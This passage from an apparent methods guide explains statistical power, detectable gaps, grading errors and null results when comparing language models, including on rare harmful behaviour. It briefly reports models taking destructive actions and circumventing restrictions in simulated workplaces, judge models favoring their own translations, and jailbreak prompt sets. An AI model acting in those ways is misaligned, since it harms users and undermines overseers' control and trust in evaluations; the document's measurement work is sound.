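3. Repeat several thousand times. The share of repetitions with a significant result in A's favor is the power.

The assumed gap should be one that would matter to the evaluator or that earlier work makes plausible. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap only restates the p-value, as Card and colleagues point out. The 33% for A and B is the power to detect a hypothetical true gap of 4 points. The comparison's actual power is unknown because the true gap is unknown.

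### More items or more responses per item

When the models give several responses to each item, V has separate parts for the items and the responses. Miller writes it as

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

Here ω² is the variance across items of the gap between the two models' expected scores, σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's average variance across responses to the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per item. As with a single score, more responses per item shrink only the σ² terms, so the minimum detectable effect for generalized accuracy cannot fall below 2.80 × √(ω²/n), a limit that only new items can lower.

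Miller illustrates the formula with two examples, both of which contain a slip. In the first, the evaluators score each item by the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, so there is no response noise. Each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Miller takes ω² to be 1/9 and concludes that detecting a gap of 3 points requires 969 items. But an even spread has a variance of 1/12, so his assumptions give

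ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × (0.5 × 1/12) = 1/12

and n = 7.85 × (1/12)/0.03², or about 727 items. A variance of 1/9 would be correct for a correlation of one third. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still sensible, since detecting a 3-point gap at the running example's 14% discordance would take about 1,220.

His second example has 198 items and adds response noise, with σ² equal to 1/6 for each model:

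| Responses per item | Corrected V | Miller's detectable gap (points) | Corrected detectable gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/3 = 0.417 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 1/12 + 1/30 = 0.117 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 1/12 = 0.083 | – | 5.7 |

In August 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* still gave the original figures, a fall from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The error makes extra responses look slightly less useful than they are under Miller's assumptions.

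New items are still better than repeats if both cost the same. Under the corrected assumptions, with 2,000 responses per model, the detectable gap is 6.8 points for 200 items answered ten times each and 4.0 points for 2,000 items answered once each. Answering 1,000 items once is as good as answering 200 items an unlimited number of times.

But writing an item often costs far more than running it. If a new item costs c times as much as a pair of responses, one from each model, the most efficient number of responses per item is √(c × (σ_A² + σ_B²)/ω²). In Miller's example this is 2√c, so ten responses per item is best if an item costs 25 times as much as a pair of responses. If the benchmark already has plenty of unused items, c is close to zero and one response per item is best.

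### How much of the noise comes from responses

Miller's assumptions are not very realistic for pass/fail items. They imply that two models answering each item once would get different results on 42% of items, and that a single model's result would change from one run to the next on a third of items. Wang measured both kinds of noise in real models.

Wang found that response noise is typically larger than item noise in paired comparisons, at least at the temperatures of 0.7 to 1 that evaluators commonly use. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to items was usually less than half of the standard error due to responses. It was only about one sixth for two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging 36 responses per item in that case would let evaluators detect gaps about a quarter as large as they could with one response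 per item.

Lowering the temperature shifts some of the noise from responses to items. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, response noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This supports Miller's warning that a lower temperature does not make a comparison more precise.

For A and B, the value of repeated runs depends on whether the 14% of discordant items reflect consistent differences between the models or random variation in their responses. If both models always answered the same way, all the noise would come from the items, and the detectable gap on 200 items would stay at 7.4 points however often evaluators repeated the run. If the standard error due to items were half of that due to responses, item noise would make up a fifth of V. Ten responses per item would then lower the detectable gap to 3.9 points, and no number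 of responses would lower it below 3.3. In that case, evaluators could detect a 4-point gap with either 690 items answered once or 200 items answered ten times. Evaluators can't tell from a single run which case applies, but two or three runs of each model on the same items would give them a rough idea.

Wang gives another example, for two models scoring about 50% on the 164 problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison of single responses needs an observed gap of 11 points for p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging responses reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. If the true gap were the same size as the threshold, power would be only 50%. For 80% power, the true gap would have to be roughly 15, 11, and 3 to 6 points, respectively.

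Averaging many responses per question can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true/false questions on which A has a 60% chance of being right each time and B has a 61% chance. With one response per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, too large to detect the 1-point gap. With enough responses the gap becomes significant, yet both models would score 100% if they answered by majority vote. In another example, A solves every problem 10% of the time, while B always solves half of them and never solves the other half. B has a much higher average, but A is more useful to someone who can check solutions automatically and request many attempts. More responses make the average more precise, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the average is the right measure.

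### Power calculations for repeated runs

Some studies treat each complete run of a benchmark as one observation and calculate how many runs they need. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran each configuration 30 times. Across six tasks, it tested 10 reasoning strategies (procedures for prompting a model and searching through its answers) on one model, and a simple prompt on 12 models. On multi-step trivia questions, the top strategy beat the second-best in only 77% of runs.

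Their power calculation has two stages. They first calculated the largest standard deviation in a system's score between runs at which a t-test could still detect a 5-point gap with 90% power. This was 2.1 points, which corresponds to about five runs per system. They then calculated how many runs they would need to show, with 80% power, that the standard deviation exceeded 2.1 points, assuming it was really 4. They needed at least 9 runs and chose 30 to leave a wide margin.

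The 9 runs are therefore enough to show that scores are noisy, but not to compare two systems. With a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point gap with 90% power takes about 15 runs of each system, so the 30 chosen were more than enough. The median width of the 95% intervals was about 5 points with 3 runs. With 10 runs, it fell to 2.3 points for strategies and 3.2 for models, and with 30 runs, to 1.7 and 1.9.

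Each task had between 50 and 109 items, and every run used the same ones, so the calculation covers only benchmark accuracy. With 100 items and Miller's corrected variance of 1/12, even unlimited runs could not reduce the detectable gap in generalized accuracy below about 8 points. Potatmitis and colleagues also found that setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation between runs. In several cases scores varied more at zero than at 0.7, so evaluators should not assume that a single run at zero is repeatable.

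Five runs are often too few to detect even large effects. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, calculated the power of earlier studies that repeated each query five times. For a single comparison, a rank test had 15% to 19% power to detect a large effect. Reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 repeats.

### Scores near the ceiling

When both models pass nearly every item, the gap between their scores must be small. The models also disagree on fewer items, which reduces the noise, but the gap shrinks faster than its standard error. Suppose A fails half as often as B, and the discordance rate equals B's failure rate. The number of items needed to detect the difference is then about 31.4 divided by B's failure rate, which is about 160 items if B fails 20% of them, 790 if B fails 4%, and 3,140 if B fails 1%. Failure rates this low are common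 in safety testing, where *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) found that none of eight test suites had 80% power to detect a halving from 1%.

Replacing items that every model passes with items of suitable difficulty would add discordant items and increase the power of McNemar's test. Removing the easy items without replacing them would not help, because concordant items have no effect on the test.

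Card and colleagues found that SST-2, which tests whether models can classify film reviews as positive or negative, had too few items to reliably detect small improvements. The best model in May 2020 scored 97.2%, and with 1,821 items the minimum detectable effect was 1.02 points, so a new model would have had to eliminate more than a third of the remaining errors to have a good chance of a significant result. They suggested expanding or retiring such test sets.

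### Grading errors

Graders make mistakes, whether they are people, programs or other language models. Let sensitivity be the share of truly passing responses that the grader passes, and specificity the share of truly failing responses that it fails. A model whose true score is p then receives a graded score of

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the grader is equally accurate for both models, the constant terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

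graded gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity shrinks a true gap of 4 points to 3.2. It also creates false disagreements between the models, which raise the discordance rate in the running example from 14% to 27% if the grader's errors on the two models' responses are independent. Together, these effects triple the number of items needed to detect the gap, from about 690 to about 2,070, and reduce the power of a 200-item comparison from 33% to 14%. Errors that affect both models in the same way, such as those from a wrong answer key, would add fewer false disagreements but would still shrink the gap.

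Some grading errors are much larger. Singh scored the same model responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two rules for finding the final answer in the text. The model scored 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. If the second rule graded every response correctly and the first rule's only errors were marking correct answers wrong, the first had a sensitivity of 41% and would have shrunk a 4-point gap to 1.6 points.

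The formula fails when the grader's error rate differs between the models. Suppose two models both have a true score of 80%, but the grader marks 95% of one model's correct responses as correct and 90% of the other's. Their measured scores would differ by 4 points, and a larger benchmark would make this false gap more statistically significant.

Language models that grade their own answers may create this kind of error. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translated them into English and graded all three sets of translations. Each model ranked its own translations first on average. The models also favored their own translations of texts written by people, so the choice of texts does not fully explain the result. An evaluator can check for unequal grading by having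 people regrade a random sample of each model's responses and comparing the rates of grading errors.

### Underpowered comparisons and exaggerated gaps

When power is low, significant results also tend to exaggerate the true gap, and they can favor the worse model. On 200 items, A and B differ significantly only if the observed gap is at least 5.2 points. If the true gap is 4 points, every significant result in A's favor exaggerates it, and the average significant gap is about 6.9 points. With 690 items, that average would be about 4.5 points. If the true gap were only 1 point, 200 items would give a significant result about 7% of the time. Those significant gaps would average about 6 points in size, and roughly one in seven would favor the worse model.

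Card and colleagues raised this problem with language-processing researchers in 2020. In their example, two models that agree on 90% of items differ by 2 points. With 500 items, their simulation gave a power of 25%, and significant results exaggerated the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

They also examined GLUE, then a leading benchmark of language understanding. They collected 119 accuracy comparisons from 14 papers and used the predictions of 10 strong models to estimate how often models agree on each task. For three of the tasks, the average improvement claimed by papers was well below what the test set could reliably detect:

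| Task | Items | Detectable gap (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (resolving pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (judging film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| QQP (matching duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of past comparisons on the benchmark had adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test, so the researchers had to predict both the power and the result from other comparisons. The estimate is rough, and the models it covers are now long out of date.

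Studies with human raters were often smaller still. Among 117 comparisons in 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three raters and 100 items. With typical variation between raters, that design would be underpowered to detect differences between models smaller than a fifth of the rating scale.

Recent audits suggest that the problem persists, although they cover narrow areas. Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with compressed versions of themselves on four benchmarks, using 500 items for each of the 16 comparisons. The largest gap was 3.2 points. The minimum detectable effect was 4.0 points if the discordance rate was 10%, and 2.8 points if it was 5%. They had not kept the item-level results, so they could not tell which rate was right. At 12%, the median discordance rate that Singh measured for compressed models, the minimum detectable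 effect would be 4.3 points.

*JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much AI judges' decisions change with the wording of the prompt, checked whether it had enough data to detect an effect as large as the one it reported for each result. For 36 of the 87 results, it did not. None of the 36 were on the coherence task, where the effects were largest, but they made up about half of the results on the other three tasks. *JudgeSense* therefore based its main claims on pooled data. The check is only approximate, because the reported effects are themselves noisy estimates.

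A significant result does not prove that the sample was large enough. Xu and colleagues justify their 200 texts per language by pointing out that the models' rankings of themselves differed significantly from the rankings their rivals gave them. That is evidence of a bias, but a study with low power can also find a significant difference, and when it does, it will probably overstate the size. A better justification is a sample size calculated beforehand from the smallest gap that would matter and a discordance rate from earlier data.

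## Comparing models on rare harmful behaviour

Safety evaluators often compare models on behaviour that appears in 1% of responses or fewer. Halving the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% may matter a great deal to users, but the difference is only half a percentage point, and most benchmarks are too small to detect it.

### Why halving a low failure rate is hard to detect

If one model fails at a rate p and another at p/2, and each answers its own n prompts, the gap between their failure rates is p/2, with a standard error of roughly √(1.5p/n). The standard error shrinks only with the square root of p, so if failures become 100 times rarer, the gap becomes 100 times smaller but its standard error only 10 times smaller.

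| Failure rates | Gap (points) | Standard error with 1,000 prompts per model (points) | Prompts per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 4 | 1.06 | 550 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.39 | 4,670 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 47,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.005 | 0.04 | 471,000 |

The last column comes from the standard power formula for a two-sided test at the 5% level. A one-sided test needs 3,679 prompts per model for the 1% case. In every row, the two models together would produce about 70 failures. Power depends on the number of failures, so a larger prompt set helps only by producing more of them.

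Giving both models the same prompts barely reduces the number of prompts needed unless the models tend to fail on the same ones. In the 1% case, the number drops from 4,670 to about 1,560 if the safer model fails only on prompts where the other also fails.

Bandana Kaur of the security firm APIsec simulated the power of eight public evaluation suites for *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026. The test was a one-sided z-test of a 1% failure rate against 0.5%. The standard formula gives similar results for the four suites below:

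| Suite | Prompts | Kaur's simulated power | Formula, one-sided | Formula, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 16% | 9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 20% | 13% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 24% | 15% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 59% | 47% |

These figures are too optimistic for the smaller suites, because the z-test is unreliable when failures are few. With 520 prompts per model, a difference between zero and three failures is significant under the z-test (one-sided p = 0.04) but not under Fisher's exact test (one-sided p = 0.12). With a suite of AdvBench's size, Fisher's test would detect the halving only about 13% of the time if one-sided and 7% if two-sided.

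These calculations assume the failure rates, and not all of the suites measure harmful behavior. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that check for unnecessary refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages therefore show what prompt sets of these sizes could detect, not how good the suites are. At a failure rate of 8%, half of the eight suites had adequate power.

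### What a count of zero shows

The usual standard error is no use for a model with no harmful responses, because it is zero. An evaluator can instead find the failure rate q at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts, q is 0.57%, or about one in 174, which is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, provided that n exceeds 30. If a model showed no harmful behaviour on 200 alignment questions, the rule would put the upper limit at 1.5%.

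Evaluators need 2,995 trials with no harmful behaviour to bring the limit below 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates this number for false alarms by software that detects AI-written text. The calculation is valid only if the evaluators fix the number of trials in advance. An evaluator who keeps adding prompts and decides when to stop based on the results would need a different method.

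Developers sometimes report a zero without any such limit. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model's refusal rate on harmless requests as 0% with no margin of error, and Claude Fable 5's as 0.01% (± 0.01%).

If two equally safe models answer the same number of prompts, each failure is equally likely to come from either, so the probability that all x failures come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)^x. This two-sided p-value is 0.062 for zero failures against five and 0.031 for zero against six. Fisher's exact test gives almost the same values when the prompt sets are large. Zero against five is therefore not significant at the 5% level, whether each model answered 500 prompts or 50,000, though it would be significant in a one-sided test planned in advance (p = 0.031).

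OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several comparisons in which one model's reported rate is zero. In simulated workplaces, without extra instructions about when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and circumvented restrictions in 0.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0.0% for both. If Astra had no failures at all, it would take about 210 runs per model to get a split of zero failures against six for destructive actions, and about 1,500 for circumvented restrictions.

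A comparison can provide strong evidence of a difference even when one group has no events. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* criticizes medical researchers who conclude that their sample was too small whenever this happens. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 75 prompts per language and found no unsafe responses in English but some in every other language. A one-sided Fisher test gave p = 0.0013. The grading is the weaker part of this result, because a small classifier labeled the responses and the study did not check whether its errors varied by language.

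### Bounding one rate and comparing two

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model fails less than 1% of the time has an easier task than one who wants to know whether it fails less often than another model:

| Aim | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| Bound one model's rate below 1%, if it has no failures | 299 |
| Show that a model that never fails is safer than one that fails 1% of the time (80% power) | 790 |
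| Bound one model's rate below 1%, if its true rate is 0.5% (80% chance of success) | 1,940 |
| Show that a model that fails 0.5% of the time is safer than one that fails 1% of the time (80% power) | 4,670 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for the first aim but not for the others. Kaur notes that seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to bound a rate, and concludes that a benchmark can be large enough for this even when it is too small to compare models.

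However, the first row requires a run with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 prompts without a failure only 22% of the time. For an 80% chance of no failures, its true rate would have to be about 0.07%. The third row allows for some failures and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact interval for a pass/fail rate that gives the limit described above when there are no failures.

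If two models each complete 520 prompts without a failure, each probably fails less than 0.57% of the time, but the results don't show which is safer. One could fail once in 250 prompts and the other once in a million. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower Clopper–Pearson limit stays at zero until a failure occurs, so clean runs cannot show that either model's failure rate is above zero.

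### How much a clean result should change a belief

A confidence limit describes which failure rates fit the data. Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should shift someone's belief between two possible rates, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate of p/2. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For a clean run on n independent prompts it is

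Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the rate is elevated by Λ gives the new odds. Kaur expresses the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. For 520 prompts, the values are:

| Elevated rate | Clean run (bits) | Odds multiplied by | One failure (bits) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 | 0.07 | 2.772 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 1.882 | 0.27 | 0.879 | 0.54 |
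| 0.1% | 0.375 | 0.77 | 0.625 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.038 | 0.97 | 0.963 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 1.99 |

If the elevated rate is 1%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures divides the odds that the model has that rate by about 14. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, the same result hardly changes the odds, because 520 prompts would probably produce no failures whether or not the rate is elevated.

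Kaur emphasizes that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure when the elevated rate is above 0.13%, and weaker below that. But the bits measure only the strength of the evidence, not its direction. In the first two rows, a single failure also makes the elevated rate less likely, because a model failing at that rate would usually have produced more failures. The two results favor opposite conclusions only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, so a clean run outweighs contrary evidence from a single failure only between 0.13% and about 0.27%.

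The strong evidence in the first row is also hard to obtain, because a model that fails at the acceptable rate of 0.5% has only a 7% chance of answering 520 prompts without failing once.

Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator would need a clean run that cuts the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. For elevated rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur argues that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence for harms that rare.

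All of these figures assume independent trials, but many safety prompts are variations on a few templates. Suppose the 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. A beta-binomial model, which lets each group have its own failure rate, would raise the upper limit after a run with no failures from 0.57% to about 1.2%.

The unit of counting also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled per prompt. The 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% applies to the share of prompts flagged, not the share of harmful responses, which is what users would experience.

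### Grading errors at low failure rates

When failures are rare, a grader's false alarms can easily outnumber them. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If a test for it wrongly flags just 1 healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

Suppose a model gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time, and a grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of safe responses. The grader would flag 1.10% of all responses, and about 91% of those flags would be false. If a second model gave harmful responses half as often, the grader would flag 1.05% of its responses. Detecting this difference would take about 680,000 prompts per model, compared with 47,000 if the grader made no mistakes. Having people check the flagged responses would remove most false flags with modest effort, since they would need to check only about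 1% of responses.

Missed failures are harder to find because they are among the many responses the grader passed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when they found none. If a grader detects only half of harmful responses and flags none on 520 prompts, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is about 1.1% instead of 0.57%.

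### Ways to gain power and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to use more prompts. OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 54,000 independent tasks per model, a test would have 80% power to detect a halving of a rate of about 0.09%. An evaluation of this size needs an automated grader as well as more computing time. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI cautions that use outside the company may differ.

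Evaluators can also learn more from each query by estimating its probability of producing harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses these estimates to forecast risk on new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For instance, if 99.9% of queries are at or below τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it. The forecast depends on new queries resembling those in the evaluation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which makes similar forecasts, warns that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

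Graded severity scores use information that a pass/fail score discards. If the difference between two models' severity scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point, about 785 prompts are enough to detect an average gap of 0.1 points. But the average could improve because mild violations became less common while severe ones stayed as frequent, so even a precisely measured improvement would not show a developer that severe harm had become rarer.

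A stricter pass/fail rule has a similar drawback. Anthropic grades conservatively to reveal a wider variety of failures. On harmful requests sent without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The rule produced enough failures to compare the models, but many were not what most readers would picture as harmful responses.

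The judge's instructions can affect the measured rate of harmful responses more than the difference between models does. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used 12 versions of the instructions with the same AI judge. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and rewording alone accounted for most of the variation across the models tested. Evaluators should therefore choose the scoring rule before the comparison and use the same one for both models.

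Another remedy is to choose prompts that provoke failures more often. Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes 4,670 prompts per model when the initial rate is 1%, but only 550 when it is 8%. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that its standard test for disallowed content no longer gave a useful signal because recent models handled it almost perfectly. It planned to publish results from a harder set instead. But the failure rate on difficult prompts does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, as OpenAI states in its Astra system card.

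Selecting difficult prompts can also bias a comparison. Suppose two models each always fail on 1% of prompts, with no overlap. On a test made from the first model's failures, the first would fail every time and the second never, although they are equally safe overall. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, has this weakness because attacker models generated them to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects those earlier models to score lower. An evaluator could reduce the bias by selecting prompts with a third model, or by drawing equally on the failures of both.

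For attacks that adapt to the model's answers, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 attempts. A campaign's value as evidence depends on how often it succeeds against unsafe models and against acceptable ones. If those rates were 90% and 10%, one failed campaign would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 0.1%. If they were 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than that one. Measuring the first rate requires a reference model known to be unsafe. The second is harder to estimate because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

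Finally, a total failure rate depends on the mix of harms in the prompt set. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes weighting each category by how common it is in real use, since a 1% failure rate affects far more people in a common category than in a rare one. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of prompts in two categories, but 99% of real requests belong to the first. A fails on 1% of the first category and 5% of the second, and B fails on 2% of each. B has the lower failure rate on the benchmark (2% against 3%), but A would fail about half as often as B in real use.

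## What a non-significant difference does and does not establish

A leads B by 4 points on the 200 alignment questions, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.13. Strictly, this means that the data do not rule out a true difference of zero at the 5% threshold. They also fail to rule out many other differences. An evaluator can test any hypothetical lead in the same way as zero, by counting how many standard errors (2.6 points each) separate it from the observed 4 points:

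| Hypothetical true lead of A (points) | p-value |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

A true lead of 8 points fits the results as well as no lead at all, and every lead in between fits better.

### Reading the confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval contains every value that the test would not reject at the 5% threshold. For A's lead, the interval runs from −1.2 to +9.2 points. The comparison therefore rules out a large advantage for B but not a 9-point advantage for A.

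Suppose two other models disagreed on 14% of 20,000 items but had the same score. The result would also be non-significant, but the interval for their difference would be ±0.5 points, which rules out any difference as large as 1 point. If two models tied on only 20 items, each passing one that the other failed, the interval would be about ±18 points by the Bonett–Price method. The p-value is 1 in both cases, so you can't tell from it whether a test showed precisely that there is little or no difference or provided almost no information.

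Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, recommend using the confidence interval to interpret a null result, since it contains the values that the data do not refute. If those values cluster tightly around zero, a researcher can be confident that the true value is close to zero, but if they range widely, the researcher has to be cautious.

### Stronger readings and the evidence they need

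A non-significant difference does not show that two models are equal. The confidence interval always has some width, so even with more data, a comparison could show only that the difference is small. Two different models are also unlikely to have exactly the same true score. Even if their scores were equal, the models would not be interchangeable. A and B gave different results on 28 of the 200 items, and an evaluator would have to examine those items to learn whether the models fail in the same situations.

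A non-significant result also does not establish the weaker claim that the difference is negligible. In the example, B failed 40 items and A failed 32, so B failed a quarter more often. To call a difference negligible, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and the whole confidence interval has to lie within that margin. Equivalence tests are based on this idea. With a margin of 2 points, the tie on 20,000 items would meet this standard, but the result for A and B would not.

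A non-significant difference does not make the ranking arbitrary. Someone who had to choose one of these models, at equal cost and with no other information, should still choose A. In bootstrap resamples of the 200 items, A would lead about 92% of the time and B about 5%. These percentages favor A too much if there is good reason to expect the models to be close. If A's true lead were only 1 point, A would come out ahead on about 61% of new sets of 200 items and B on about 32%. An order that often reversed on new items, or a narrow interval for the difference centered near zero, would be evidence that the ranking is arbitrary.

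The claim that the benchmark cannot separate the two models is about the design, so it requires a power calculation for a gap chosen independently of the observed result. With 200 items and 14% discordance, a test would detect a true gap of 8 points about 86% of the time and a true gap of 2 points about 12% of the time. Collecting repeated responses to each item might also allow the benchmark to separate the models.

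### How far a null result should change a belief

Suppose a reader knows only that a comparison was non-significant. The strength of that evidence is a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (1 − power)/(1 − α)

The top is the probability of a non-significant result if a gap of a stated size exists, and the bottom is its probability if the models are equal (α is the significance threshold). The ratio multiplies the odds that the gap exists, as in Kaur's calculation for safety tests with no failures. For a reader who starts out thinking that a 4-point gap and no gap are equally likely, the results at 14% discordance are:

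| Items | Power | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the gap after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 0.71 | 41% |
| 340 | 50% | 0.53 | 34% |
| 690 | 80% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 1,140 | 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

A null result on 200 items should hardly change the reader's mind, while one on 1,140 items is strong evidence against a 4-point gap.

However, this ratio treats all non-significant results alike, and a reader who knows the observed gap should use it. An observed lead of 4 points is about 3.2 times as likely if A's true lead is 4 points as if the models are equal, so belief in the gap should rise from 50% to 76% instead of falling to 41%. Part of the increase comes from testing a hypothesis that matches the result exactly. If the reader had considered a 4-point gap equally likely in either direction, the ratio would be 1.6 and belief would rise to 62%.

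The size of the observed gap still matters when a test has high power. With 690 items, a tie would be about 50 times as likely if the systems were equal as if A's true lead were 4 points. An observed lead of 2.7 points for A would also be non-significant, but it would be 4 times as likely if A's true lead were 4 points as if the systems were equal. The ratio of 0.21 in the table is an average over non-significant results like these.

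### Power computed from the observed difference

After a null result, researchers sometimes calculate the power of their test by assuming that the true difference equals the observed one. They then treat high "observed power" as support for the null hypothesis, reasoning that a powerful test would have found a real difference. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 journals that recommended power calculations after the experiment, and at least two journals asked authors for them.

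The p-value completely determines observed power, so observed power adds no information. In a two-sided z-test at the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, 0.13 gives 33% and 0.5 gives 10%. A non-significant result from this test never has high observed power, so the argument that high observed power supports the null hypothesis can never apply. Observed power also doesn't measure precision. If one model led another by 0.4 points on 20,000 items, with the same 14% discordance, the p-value would again be 0.13 and the observed power 33%, but the interval would run from −0.1 to +0.9 points, compared with −1.2 to +9.2 for A and B.

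Hoenig and Heisey also show that treating higher observed power as stronger support for the null hypothesis leads to a contradiction, which they call the "power approach paradox". Of two non-significant results, the one with higher observed power has the lower p-value, so it is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, yet this reasoning counts it as stronger evidence for it.

A related mistake is to treat the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true difference. The confidence interval for A and B includes a 9-point lead for A, even though the comparison had about 93% power to detect a gap of that size. Someone who rules out a 9-point gap because the test would probably have detected it is using only the fact that the result was non-significant, and ignoring the observed 4-point gap in A's favor. In a similar example from Hoenig and Heisey, the estimate is 2 and the 95%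 interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The data do not refute a true value of 4, although the test had 97% power to detect it.

A non-significant result from a test with adequate power does not establish that two systems are equal. If it did, more precise data would make equality harder to establish. With 200 items, any observed gap below 5.2 points is non-significant, but with 20,000 items the gap has to be below about 0.5 points, even though the larger test is much better at showing that a difference is small. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) used Hoenig and Heisey's argument to persuade behavioral ecologists to report confidence intervals instead of power when a test fails to reject the null hypothesis.

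Some methodologists think this criticism is applied too broadly. *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, but defends other calculations that use observed effect sizes. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that a power analysis can be valid even if a researcher does it after collecting the data. Such an analysis is valid if the difference it assumes is chosen independently of the results, for example as the smallest gap that would matter to the evaluator.

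### Significant for one model but not for another

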